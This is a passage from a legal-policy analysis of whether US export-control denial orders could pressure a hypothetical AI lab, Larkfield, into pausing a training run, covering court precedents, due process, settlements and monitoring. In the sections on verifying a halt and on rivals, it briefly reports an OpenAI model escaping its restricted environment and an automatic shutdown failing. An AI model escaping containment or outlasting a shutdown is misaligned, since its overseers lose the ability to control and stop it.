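*Changji Esquel v. Raimondo*, a 2022 decision by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, shows how hard the first kind of claim is to win. Commerce had put a textile company in Xinjiang on the Entity List over alleged forced labour, and the company argued that ECRA did not allow listings for human-rights abuses. The court agreed to consider the claim despite the exemption, but required the company to show that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition that was clear and mandatory. The company failed because ECRA lets Commerce use export controls to serve American foreign policy, which can include human rights. Under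 this test, Commerce can misread ECRA and still win, as long as the mistake is not plain. In a 2025 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a long throw made as a last resort in American football.

### The Legion suit

The only known lawsuit against the June 2026 licence requirement came from one of Anthropic's customers. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, depended on Anthropic's models, and that some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. On 23 June, Legion asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the requirement and said it would seek an order blocking enforcement in the meantime.

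According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed that the government had exceeded its authority under ECRA, the APA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which presidents use for sanctions. ECRA's exemption is a direct obstacle to the APA claim. The emergency-powers claim seems irrelevant, since Lutnick's letter relied on ECRA and the EAR. The claim that Commerce went beyond ECRA has some force, because using a model remotely is probably not an export. Legion would still have to meet the *Changji Esquel* standard.

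Lutnick lifted the requirement a week after Legion sued. As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the case, and Commerce would presumably argue that there is nothing left to decide. Legion could reply that Lutnick kept the right to impose the requirement again. Courts sometimes hear a case after the government has stopped the conduct being challenged, if it could easily resume.

### Arguing that no export violation was imminent

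Larkfield's chances with this argument depend on which violation BIS names. If investigators have emails showing that Larkfield is about to ship servers without a licence to a Chinese company on the Entity List, a court is very unlikely to second-guess BIS.

If BIS relies on foreign prompts, Larkfield has the better reading of the law, but that is not enough under *Changji Esquel*, and BIS can point to the reservation in its 2014 opinion. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes, but it based that ruling on the APA, so the ruling may not help Larkfield much. Larkfield's best legal argument might face an easier standard in the internal appeal than in court, though Larkfield would have to persuade the head of BIS.

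Larkfield should win even in court if BIS names the Texas training run as the violation, because the run exports nothing, but a competent official would not write such an order.

### Arguing that the export case is a pretext

The official would more likely write about the server in Norway and leave training out. Larkfield would then have to argue that the export case was a pretext. The Supreme Court accepted an argument like this in 2019, when it stopped Commerce from adding a citizenship question to the census because the department's stated reason was contrived. But that was another APA case, and the official's motive matters much less when a judge asks only whether BIS exceeded its powers under ECRA. If Larkfield was about to send its weights abroad without a required licence, BIS could lawfully stop it even if the official cared mainly about training.

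Larkfield could find evidence of pretext in how BIS treated its rivals, much as critics of the June letter to Anthropic did. Just Security suggested that Commerce could end such speculation by publishing what the threat was and what would fix it. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* pointed out that ten days before the letter, President Trump had told several departments to develop a test of which models were dangerous enough to need special treatment. The departments had almost certainly not finished the test when the letter was sent.

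None of this proves pretext, because an agency has to start with some company and may have good reasons for its choice. A message from a senior official telling Larkfield to pause its training run would be far better evidence. Larkfield will not pause unless it knows what the government wants, so an official who wants a pause has to make a clear demand, which would also be the best evidence for Larkfield's lawyers.

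### Two rulings on the Pentagon's label

Courts have examined the government's motives for acting against a frontier lab in two 2026 cases, which concerned its power to label a company a supply-chain risk rather than its export powers. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its Claude models, but Anthropic refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth then labelled the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which shut it out of defence work.

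The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against one of these designations on 27 August in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The D.C. Circuit upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
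| What the law covers | The risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system | The risk that "any person" will "manipulate" a product to deny its function |
| Whether bad intent matters | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Acting before hearing the company | Unlawful, because the Pentagon showed no urgency | Lawful, because the Pentagon needed to move quickly |

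The different laws explain part of the disagreement. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California judge's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the courts drew very different conclusions from the same events about why Hegseth acted and whether he could have waited.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear its case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not decided whether to rehear the case by early December, so the September ruling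 still stands.

### Denial of due process

The Constitution generally requires the government to give notice and a chance to respond before it takes away a protected interest. BIS might argue that Larkfield has no protected interest in exporting, because the Supreme Court said in 1904 that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations.

Larkfield has a good argument that it has a protected interest. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained that a company also has such an interest if the government both damages its reputation and takes away a legal right or benefit. The court cited a 1971 Supreme Court case about a law that let officials post the names of heavy drinkers and barred others from selling them liquor. A denial order similarly names a company publicly and forbids others to supply it. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit found on similar grounds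 that Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker that the Pentagon had listed as a military company, had a protected interest.

It is harder to say whether BIS must hear Larkfield before issuing the order. Judges let the government act first in an emergency, for instance when a suspected terrorist group could move its money before a hearing. An automatic update that will send weights to Norway the next day looks like an emergency too. BIS would have a much weaker case for acting first if it relied on violations that might happen at some unknown date, as it did with the Florida freight forwarder.

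The California judge saw no emergency at the Pentagon partly because the department controlled when it installed new Claude models. BIS has no such control over Larkfield's servers. Larkfield could remove the urgency by promising in writing to hold back the update until BIS had heard its side. But it would have to make that offer before BIS signed the order, and it might get no warning that an order was coming.

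The D.C. Circuit was more forgiving of late notice. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting material on 19 March, about two weeks after the designation, and Hegseth rejected the company's response on 3 June. The court held that Anthropic could no longer show that it had been harmed by not being heard earlier. BIS could make the same argument about its faster internal appeal.

Larkfield might not gain much even if it won. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit found that the State Department had denied due process to an Iranian opposition group, but left the group's terrorist designation in force while the department gave the group a chance to respond.

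### Free speech and retaliation

Larkfield could argue that the order restricts speech because it stops the company from sharing code with foreign engineers and perhaps from answering foreign users. Courts treated some encryption source code as protected speech in the 1990s, although the best-known appeals ruling against the government was withdrawn when the full court agreed to rehear the case. BIS would reply that it is controlling where a working product goes, regardless of what the code or answers express. That argument is stronger for model weights, which people don't read, than for written answers.

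Retaliation is a more promising claim. Under the test the California judge applied, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's action would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the action. The government must then prove that it would have done the same without the speech, not just that it could have.

The judge relied on the government's own statements as evidence of its motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and the Pentagon had complained in a memo about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government's conduct also did not fit its stated fear that Anthropic might sabotage its models. Hegseth had threatened to force the company to supply Claude on the grounds that it was essential to national security, and soon after the designation a senior Pentagon official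 told Anthropic that a deal was very close.

A more careful official would leave less evidence of retaliation. The judge distinguished this case from another 2026 case, in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, rejected a retaliation claim against an executive order. That order had a legitimate basis in national security, and the hostile remarks were in a separate sheet of talking points.

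To claim retaliation, Larkfield also needs to identify protected speech. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but held that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term. By the same reasoning, refusing to pause a training run is conduct, not speech. A lab that quietly kept training would have a weak retaliation claim. The claim would be stronger if the lab had publicly criticized the government's demand.

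But the Pentagon could ask for whatever contract terms it wanted, while export law gives Commerce no similar right to ask for a pause in training. Commerce therefore could not defend a denial order by saying that Larkfield had refused to pause training. It would have to show that it would have issued the order over the export violation alone, which would be difficult if the violation was minor. Larkfield could also use evidence from outside BIS's file to prove a constitutional claim. It could call its own witnesses, and a judge might order the government to hand over internal messages.

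### How far judges would defer to BIS

The D.C. Circuit majority was reluctant to second-guess the Pentagon about AI. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The majority also let Hegseth make a "clean break" with Anthropic without first working through narrower options. Such judges would probably not find that BIS had exaggerated the danger of a copy of the weights in Norway.

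The California judge accepted that the government deserves deference on national security but found that it had given very little support for its actions. Its entire justification was a four-page memo, which officials wrote after taking two of the three measures the memo was supposed to justify. BIS would normally have a stronger record, because its investigators must present evidence of a likely violation before the assistant secretary signs an order.

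The September ruling is a less useful precedent for BIS than it may look. Hegseth was deciding what the military should use in its own systems during an armed conflict, and courts generally give the government more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. A denial order, by contrast, would restrict Larkfield's dealings with private companies around the world. BIS must also identify an imminent violation of export law, a more specific test than whether a product poses a risk.

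In other ways Larkfield would be worse off than Anthropic. Both courts could review the Pentagon's evidence and reasoning, but Larkfield would mostly lack such review because of ECRA's exemption. Even the California judge, who ruled for Anthropic on almost everything else, rejected its claim that President Trump had exceeded his powers when he told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

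Larkfield would at least have some choice of court. Congress required Anthropic to bring one of its two challenges in the D.C. Circuit, but ECRA has no such requirement, so Larkfield could sue in San Francisco, where it is based.

Forecast International gives two reasons for caution about any such lawsuit. The first is that some commentators had expected courts to throw out the Pentagon's label almost at once. The second is that Dario Amodei's call for a government power to block unsafe models could make a challenge by Anthropic more awkward. Larkfield would have a similar problem if its chief executive had called for a slowdown.

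### How much of the order would pass before relief

Anthropic filed both of its cases on 9 March 2026. The California judge blocked the government's measures after 17 days and gave final judgment after 171. The D.C. Circuit refused emergency relief after 30 days and gave its final ruling after 200, even though it had agreed to speed up the case, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MLex's *Anthropic denied emergency stay of DoD supply chain risk designation* (2026) reports that, in refusing emergency relief, the judges weighed the military's wartime needs against "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

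Suppose BIS issues the order against Larkfield on 3 February 2027, and a week later Larkfield files both an internal appeal and a lawsuit. The next table shows how the two challenges would proceed at the pace of the earlier cases.

| Decision | Date | Days under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency ruling at the California court's pace | 27 February | 24 |
| Internal appeal, if everyone meets the deadlines | 4 March | 29 |
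| Emergency ruling at the D.C. Circuit's pace | 12 March | 37 |
| Internal appeal at the pace of De Geetere's | 25 May | 111 |
| Final judgment at the California court's pace | 31 July | 178 |
| Final ruling at the D.C. Circuit's pace | 29 August | All 180 |

A judge could also suspend the order within days, but would probably do so only if the government's case looked very weak. If Larkfield won an emergency ruling at either court's pace, it would have spent 13 to 21 per cent of the 180 days under the order. On the earlier estimate of $11 billion in lost foreign revenue over the whole period, that would cost it $1.5 billion to $2.3 billion. If it lost both the emergency ruling and the internal appeal, it would almost certainly remain under the order for all 180 days.

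Losing both seems more likely. If Larkfield had, as a rough guess, a one-in-three chance of relief after about five weeks, it would spend an average of about 130 days under the order. Its chances would be much worse if BIS had caught it shipping chips to a restricted customer, and considerably better if an official had demanded in writing that it pause training after it criticised the government.

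The lawsuit could continue after the order expired. Federal courts, unlike the judge in De Geetere's appeal, can rule on an action that has ended if it didn't last long enough to be fully litigated and the same company is likely to face it again. Few cases reach a final ruling within 180 days, so Larkfield would mainly have to show that BIS might well issue another order. Winning that late would not bring back the lost revenue but could stop BIS from using the same theory again.

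## Turning the pressure into a halt in training

Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary lab, loses in court and the order stays in force. The company loses foreign revenue every day, but its training run in Texas continues. An official needs Larkfield's agreement to stop the run. The official could demand a pause openly, reach an informal understanding with the company, or write a promise to pause into a settlement.

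### An open demand

The official could offer in writing to lift the order if Larkfield pauses the run, but the offer would give the company's lawyers evidence that the order was a pretext.

The offer also makes little sense under BIS's own rules, which allow a temporary denial order only to prevent an imminent export violation. If a violation is still imminent, pausing the run doesn't prevent it, so BIS has no good reason to lift the order. If Larkfield has removed the danger, such as by deleting the weights in Norway, BIS should lift the order even if training continues.

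Larkfield might accept anyway. Unless the offer defined "training", the company could decide for itself what to stop. BIS would also struggle to check whether it had stopped, because BIS can demand records about exports, and the logs of a training run in Texas are mostly not about exports. Larkfield could restart the run as soon as the order expired, and BIS could not cite the restart as grounds for a new order.

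A denial order bans exports, so Larkfield could obey even a very broad one and keep training. Some people who want AI slowed think officials don't need a clear legal power, because agencies stretch their mandates when the public is alarmed enough. For example, in September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used an old public-health law to ban many evictions, and the Supreme Court did not end the ban until the following August. That case differs from a denial order because the agency directly banned what it wanted to stop.

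### An informal understanding

An official might have more success by putting nothing in writing and telling Larkfield's chief executive by phone that a slower company would find the department easier to deal with. Larkfield may pause training whenever it likes, so a pause it calls voluntary breaks no law and gives a court little to review. If evidence of a threat came out, Larkfield could cite a 2024 Supreme Court ruling that officials may not coerce companies to suppress speech, but it would have to persuade a judge that training a model is speech.

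The White House already has an informal, voluntary agreement with the industry on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. But it does not commit the companies to stop training. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". An official who privately asked Larkfield to pause would be working against the president's stated policy, and Larkfield could complain to the White House.

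Some labs have slowed down without an order. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The delay suggests that a worried lab might welcome a request to pause. But a lab could also easily fool an official. If Larkfield had already planned a six-week delay, it could offer that delay in exchange for its export privileges without giving anything up.

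An understanding among several labs would also carry antitrust risk. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has discussed coordinating a pause with rivals, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that Altman's public support for slowing down had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. An informal call from Commerce would probably not protect the labs from such a suit.

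The official would have to trust Larkfield's account of what it had stopped. After the order expired, only fear of another would make the company keep its promise.

### A settlement

A settlement could bind Larkfield for much longer than the 180-day limit on a temporary order. BIS could end the temporary order and reduce the fine in return for a promise to limit training, backed by a suspended denial order. If Larkfield broke the promise, BIS could activate the suspended order without finding a new export violation. The suspended order could last three years, as it does for Applied Materials, or ten, as in ZTE's second settlement.

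The clause's legal basis would be weak, because ECRA is about exports and a company's consent does not normally give an agency powers that Congress withheld. But the clause might survive anyway, because Larkfield would probably have to give up its right to challenge the settlement, and outsiders can rarely sue over one.

BIS could improve its position by connecting the promise to exports. Parekh (2026), in the technology newsletter *AI*, reports that Anthropic's delay was partly meant to protect its weights better against theft. BIS could ask Larkfield not to begin its next run until an auditor had confirmed that foreign hackers could not easily steal the resulting model. This clause would delay training for a reason that export officials recognise. It would not stop training for good, because Larkfield could start as soon as it passed the audit.

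### What Larkfield would have to stop

Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a ban on AI improving itself would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. Lorica is not sure what a ban would prohibit without a clear definition. A promise to stop "training" would be unclear for the same reason.

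Labs first pre-train a model on a huge body of text and other data. They then refine it in post-training, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards the better attempts. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped quite different things when they slowed down in 2026.

| Slowdown | What the company stopped | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | Apparently, pre-training |
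| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models | Work on less capable models |
| Anthropic, from November | Pre-training of its next model | Post-training of existing models |
| Anthropic, 14 days after training each new frontier model | Using that model in research to make later models more capable | Using it for safety and security work |

If Larkfield promised only to stop pre-training, it could still spend six months improving its current model with reinforcement learning. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats training, post-training and inference (running a finished model) as activities that authorities need separate means to restrict. A finished model can help design its successor, so a strict halt would also affect how Larkfield's engineers used their own products. If the halt covered evaluations too, as OpenAI's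 did in September, it would stop some of the tests that show whether a model is safe.

A limit on computation would be simpler to write into a settlement. But Larkfield could improve its methods and get a better model from the same computation, so the limit would slow it less each year.

### Checking that training has stopped

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* describes several ways to monitor AI work, including watching what chips are doing, requiring reports, auditing companies and spying on them. Officials could easily find the data centres because they use so much power. In 2025 Anthropic forecast that training a frontier model would require a five-gigawatt data centre by 2028, which is as much power as several nuclear reactors produce. But a data centre also uses a lot of power when it only answers customers' prompts, so an inspector would need to see which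 jobs the chips were running to tell whether training had stopped.

Anthropic partly allowed this in October 2026, when it agreed to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assess its models and safety practices. The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), which probably describes the same finding, contrasts it with Dario Amodei's calls to slow down. An outside group can therefore measure a lab's pace and publish an awkward result. But Anthropic invited METR in, whereas Larkfield would admit inspectors under threat and have good reason to show them as little as possible.

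A settlement could require regular inspections. BIS's usual auditors examine export records, so BIS would need people who could read training logs, perhaps from Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These inspectors would have to confirm that the chips had stopped, because a shutdown can fail. When one of OpenAI's models escaped its restricted environment in September, a person acknowledged the alarm within 18 minutes. According to TechSpot, the automatic shutdown then failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours.

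### Waiting and training faster

Larkfield has enough cash to outlast a 180-day order, so it might refuse to promise anything. It could also move the chips that had served foreign customers to the training run. A lab would have an immediate use for any spare chips because computing capacity is scarce. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan in September for lack of capacity.

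Suppose Larkfield has 900,000 chips, divided as follows:

- 240,000 on the training run in Texas
- 360,000 on other research in the United States
- 200,000 serving American customers from the United States
- 100,000 serving foreign customers, 60,000 of them in Texas and 40,000 in Norway

The run would normally take 180 days. Progress depends on chip speed for half of that time and on staff for the other half. The order shuts down the Norwegian chips and keeps a fifth of the staff away from the code.

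| | No order | Larkfield drops its foreign customers | Larkfield serves them all from Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips on the run | 240,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 |
| Days that depend on chips | 90 | 72 | 108 |
| Days that depend on staff | 90 | 112.5 | 112.5 |
| **Length of the run** | **180 days** | **184.5 days** | **220.5 days** |

If Larkfield drops its foreign customers, the chips this frees make up for most of the lost staff, and the training run finishes less than a week late. If it keeps serving them from Texas, it has to take 40,000 chips from the run to replace the ones in Norway, and the run finishes almost six weeks late. The run would therefore be delayed more if BIS lost the argument over whether foreign prompts are exports than if it won.

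The example assumes that Larkfield can move chips freely and that a quarter more chips means a quarter more speed. In practice, chips that serve customers may be in another building or of an older type, so the gain would be smaller. These chips would be most useful for reinforcement learning, because much of that stage consists of generating answers with the model.

### Moving the weights abroad

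If Larkfield promised to stop training in the United States, it could not continue in Norway without violating the order, which forbids exporting its partly trained weights and its training code. Renting someone else's chips in Norway would still require exporting the weights. If an earlier copy was already in Norway, training it further would mean using an exported item, which the order also forbids. The exception for encrypted copies would not help Larkfield either.

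If Larkfield tried this, it would give BIS a much clearer violation than the one behind the original order. If it kept trying, BIS could seek a one-year renewal. The order is therefore quite good at keeping Larkfield's training inside the United States, but it does not stop the company from training there.

### Rivals

Parekh reports that Amodei thinks the leading American labs are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese labs by more than six to twelve months. Suppose Larkfield is three months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for six months. The rival catches up after three months and then takes the lead, so the best model in the world ends up about three months behind where it would have been. If Larkfield were not in the lead, its pause would not slow the frontier at all.

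To stop the rival too, BIS would need evidence that the rival was about to break export law. If BIS had an even chance of finding a sound case against each of five labs, and the chances were independent, it would have about a 3 per cent chance of finding one against every lab. BIS could put all five under the same licence requirement, but it would still have to wait for each lab to violate it. Chinese labs would keep training whatever happened to Larkfield.

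### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6

An order against one lab might frighten other labs into cooperating. On 26 June 2026, two weeks after Commerce restricted Anthropic's models, OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026).

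The request followed an executive order of 2 June that invited labs to give the government up to 30 days to review advanced models before release, but expressly created no mandatory licensing. HSF Kramer questions how voluntary the reviews could be once Commerce had shown what else it might do. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, write that the administration extended Anthropic's restrictions to GPT-5.6. That overstates it, since OpenAI apparently received a request rather than a licence requirement.

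The timing suggests that the threat had some effect, because OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two best models overnight. But OpenAI might have agreed to a limited release anyway, since the executive order came out ten days before the letter to Anthropic and a limited release is a small concession for good relations with the government.

OpenAI also gave up much less than a training run, since it had already trained GPT-5.6 and only delayed selling it widely. If BIS issued an order against Larkfield, the other labs would probably check their foreign customers more carefully, separate foreign staff from sensitive code and move servers back to the US. These steps would make another order harder to justify and less painful. To make the other labs stop training, officials would have to tell them that training was the real issue, which would give those labs' lawyers evidence of pretext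 too.

### Telling the government less

Before the June letter, a Lawfare article on a proposed government review of AI models said it was unclear which law would let the president force labs to take part. Labs could still choose to share models with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Officials therefore depend on the labs' goodwill for much of what they know about unreleased models.

Anthropic showed the government Fable 5 before its release and worked with officials to reduce the risks, according to HSF Kramer, but Commerce still restricted the model. The R Street Institute warns that rules that look arbitrary encourage companies to game them and comply selectively. If Larkfield thought describing its next training run might lead to a denial order, it would describe as little as it could. Officials would then know less about the training they wanted to stop.

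BIS's penalty rules still reward companies for disclosing export violations, but not for sharing training plans or reports of models misbehaving, which OpenAI has published voluntarily. Labs could stop sharing that kind of information without breaking any export rule.

### Foreign customers and other suppliers

The day after Commerce restricted Anthropic's models, the Chinese lab Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, and advertised it as free of borders. Sakana, a Japanese lab, promoted a model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser see these launches as responses to the American action. Z.ai was almost certainly developing its model before the restriction, but the restriction gave it a new selling point.

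Graylin and Rosenwasser also point to OpenRouter, a service that directs customers' prompts to many models. Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of use among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before June, and Graylin and Rosenwasser also say the Chinese models cost far less. The figures show that customers can switch to Chinese models, but not that export controls caused them to do so.

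Dean Ball, who formerly advised the Trump administration on AI, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* that the government's willingness to abruptly withdraw the best models undermined its own programme to promote American AI abroad. A lobbyist in the same article thought the episode might be a one-off. Reinsch, the former export-control official, is more pessimistic in the CSIS column. He lists night-vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption among the products for which strict American controls encouraged foreign competitors.

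These losses would also weaken the threat. If Larkfield's foreign customers moved to GLM-5.2 during the first order and stayed there, a second order would take away less revenue. Safety might also suffer. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that many Chinese models have fewer safeguards than Fable 5 and will probably match its abilities within months.

### A last resort, a misuse of export law or a new statute

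The White House described the June action as "a last resort", according to CEPA. David Sacks, as summarised by Rozenshtein, said that the weakness in Fable 5 could help someone make a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. A White House spokesman told Axios that the administration was trying to balance innovation with national security. If the danger was as serious as Sacks claimed, officials had a fair argument for using their fastest power. CEPA criticises the action but concedes that voluntary arrangements may need to be backed by coercion.

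That argument is weaker for a training run. If officials believed Larkfield's new model might break out of its data centre in Texas, they would need to stop the run within hours. A denial order would leave the run going while Larkfield lost money in Germany.

The critics object to using export law at all. The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where officials can watch physical goods pass through a few points, and that an online model passes through none. This is a good objection to the June letter but a weaker one to a denial order, which also covers servers, repairs and loans. The institute's other objection, which applies to both, is that once the government has used export law this way, any later administration can use it against any inconvenient lab without showing actual harm. CEPA asks who decides that a threat is serious enough, on what evidence and through what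 process. In a case against Larkfield, BIS could answer those questions for the export violation but not for the danger of the training run. Graylin and Rosenwasser would rather keep American models open to the world and regulate them at home.

Several writers have looked for a legal basis for a pause, though apparently few of them discuss denial orders. Rinehart (2024) complained in *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI?* that the debate had included almost no legal analysis. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that comprehensive oversight would probably require substantial new legislation, but that the government would have to rely on existing powers in the meantime. It distinguishes between controls on AI hardware, on the creation of models and on their spread. A denial order is a strong control on the spread of Larkfield's models but a very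 weak one on their creation.

Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off. In June, Amodei proposed letting the government block the release of a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with safeguards against political favouritism. Anthropic's October draft bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

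On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law that would let the government block training inside a lab as well as releases, though he still calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The government would act through a defined administrative process, and evaluators would work inside the labs with access like that of employees. Parekh explains that Amodei would block models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, rather than limit computation, and calls the result close to "a license to train". Amodei also wants labs to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but Anthropic has so far adopted only a 14-day wait.

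Such a law would avoid most of the problems with using a denial order. It would cover all frontier labs at once, define what the labs had to stop, let inspectors in and stay in force after 180 days. It could still fail in court. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) warns that limits on developing AI raise new legal questions, including whether software counts as expression and how fast an agency may make rules. Amodei has an interest in the outcome, since Anthropic could probably meet demanding rules more easily than a smaller rival.

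Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's ideas have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a broad AI bill. The bill would still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto.
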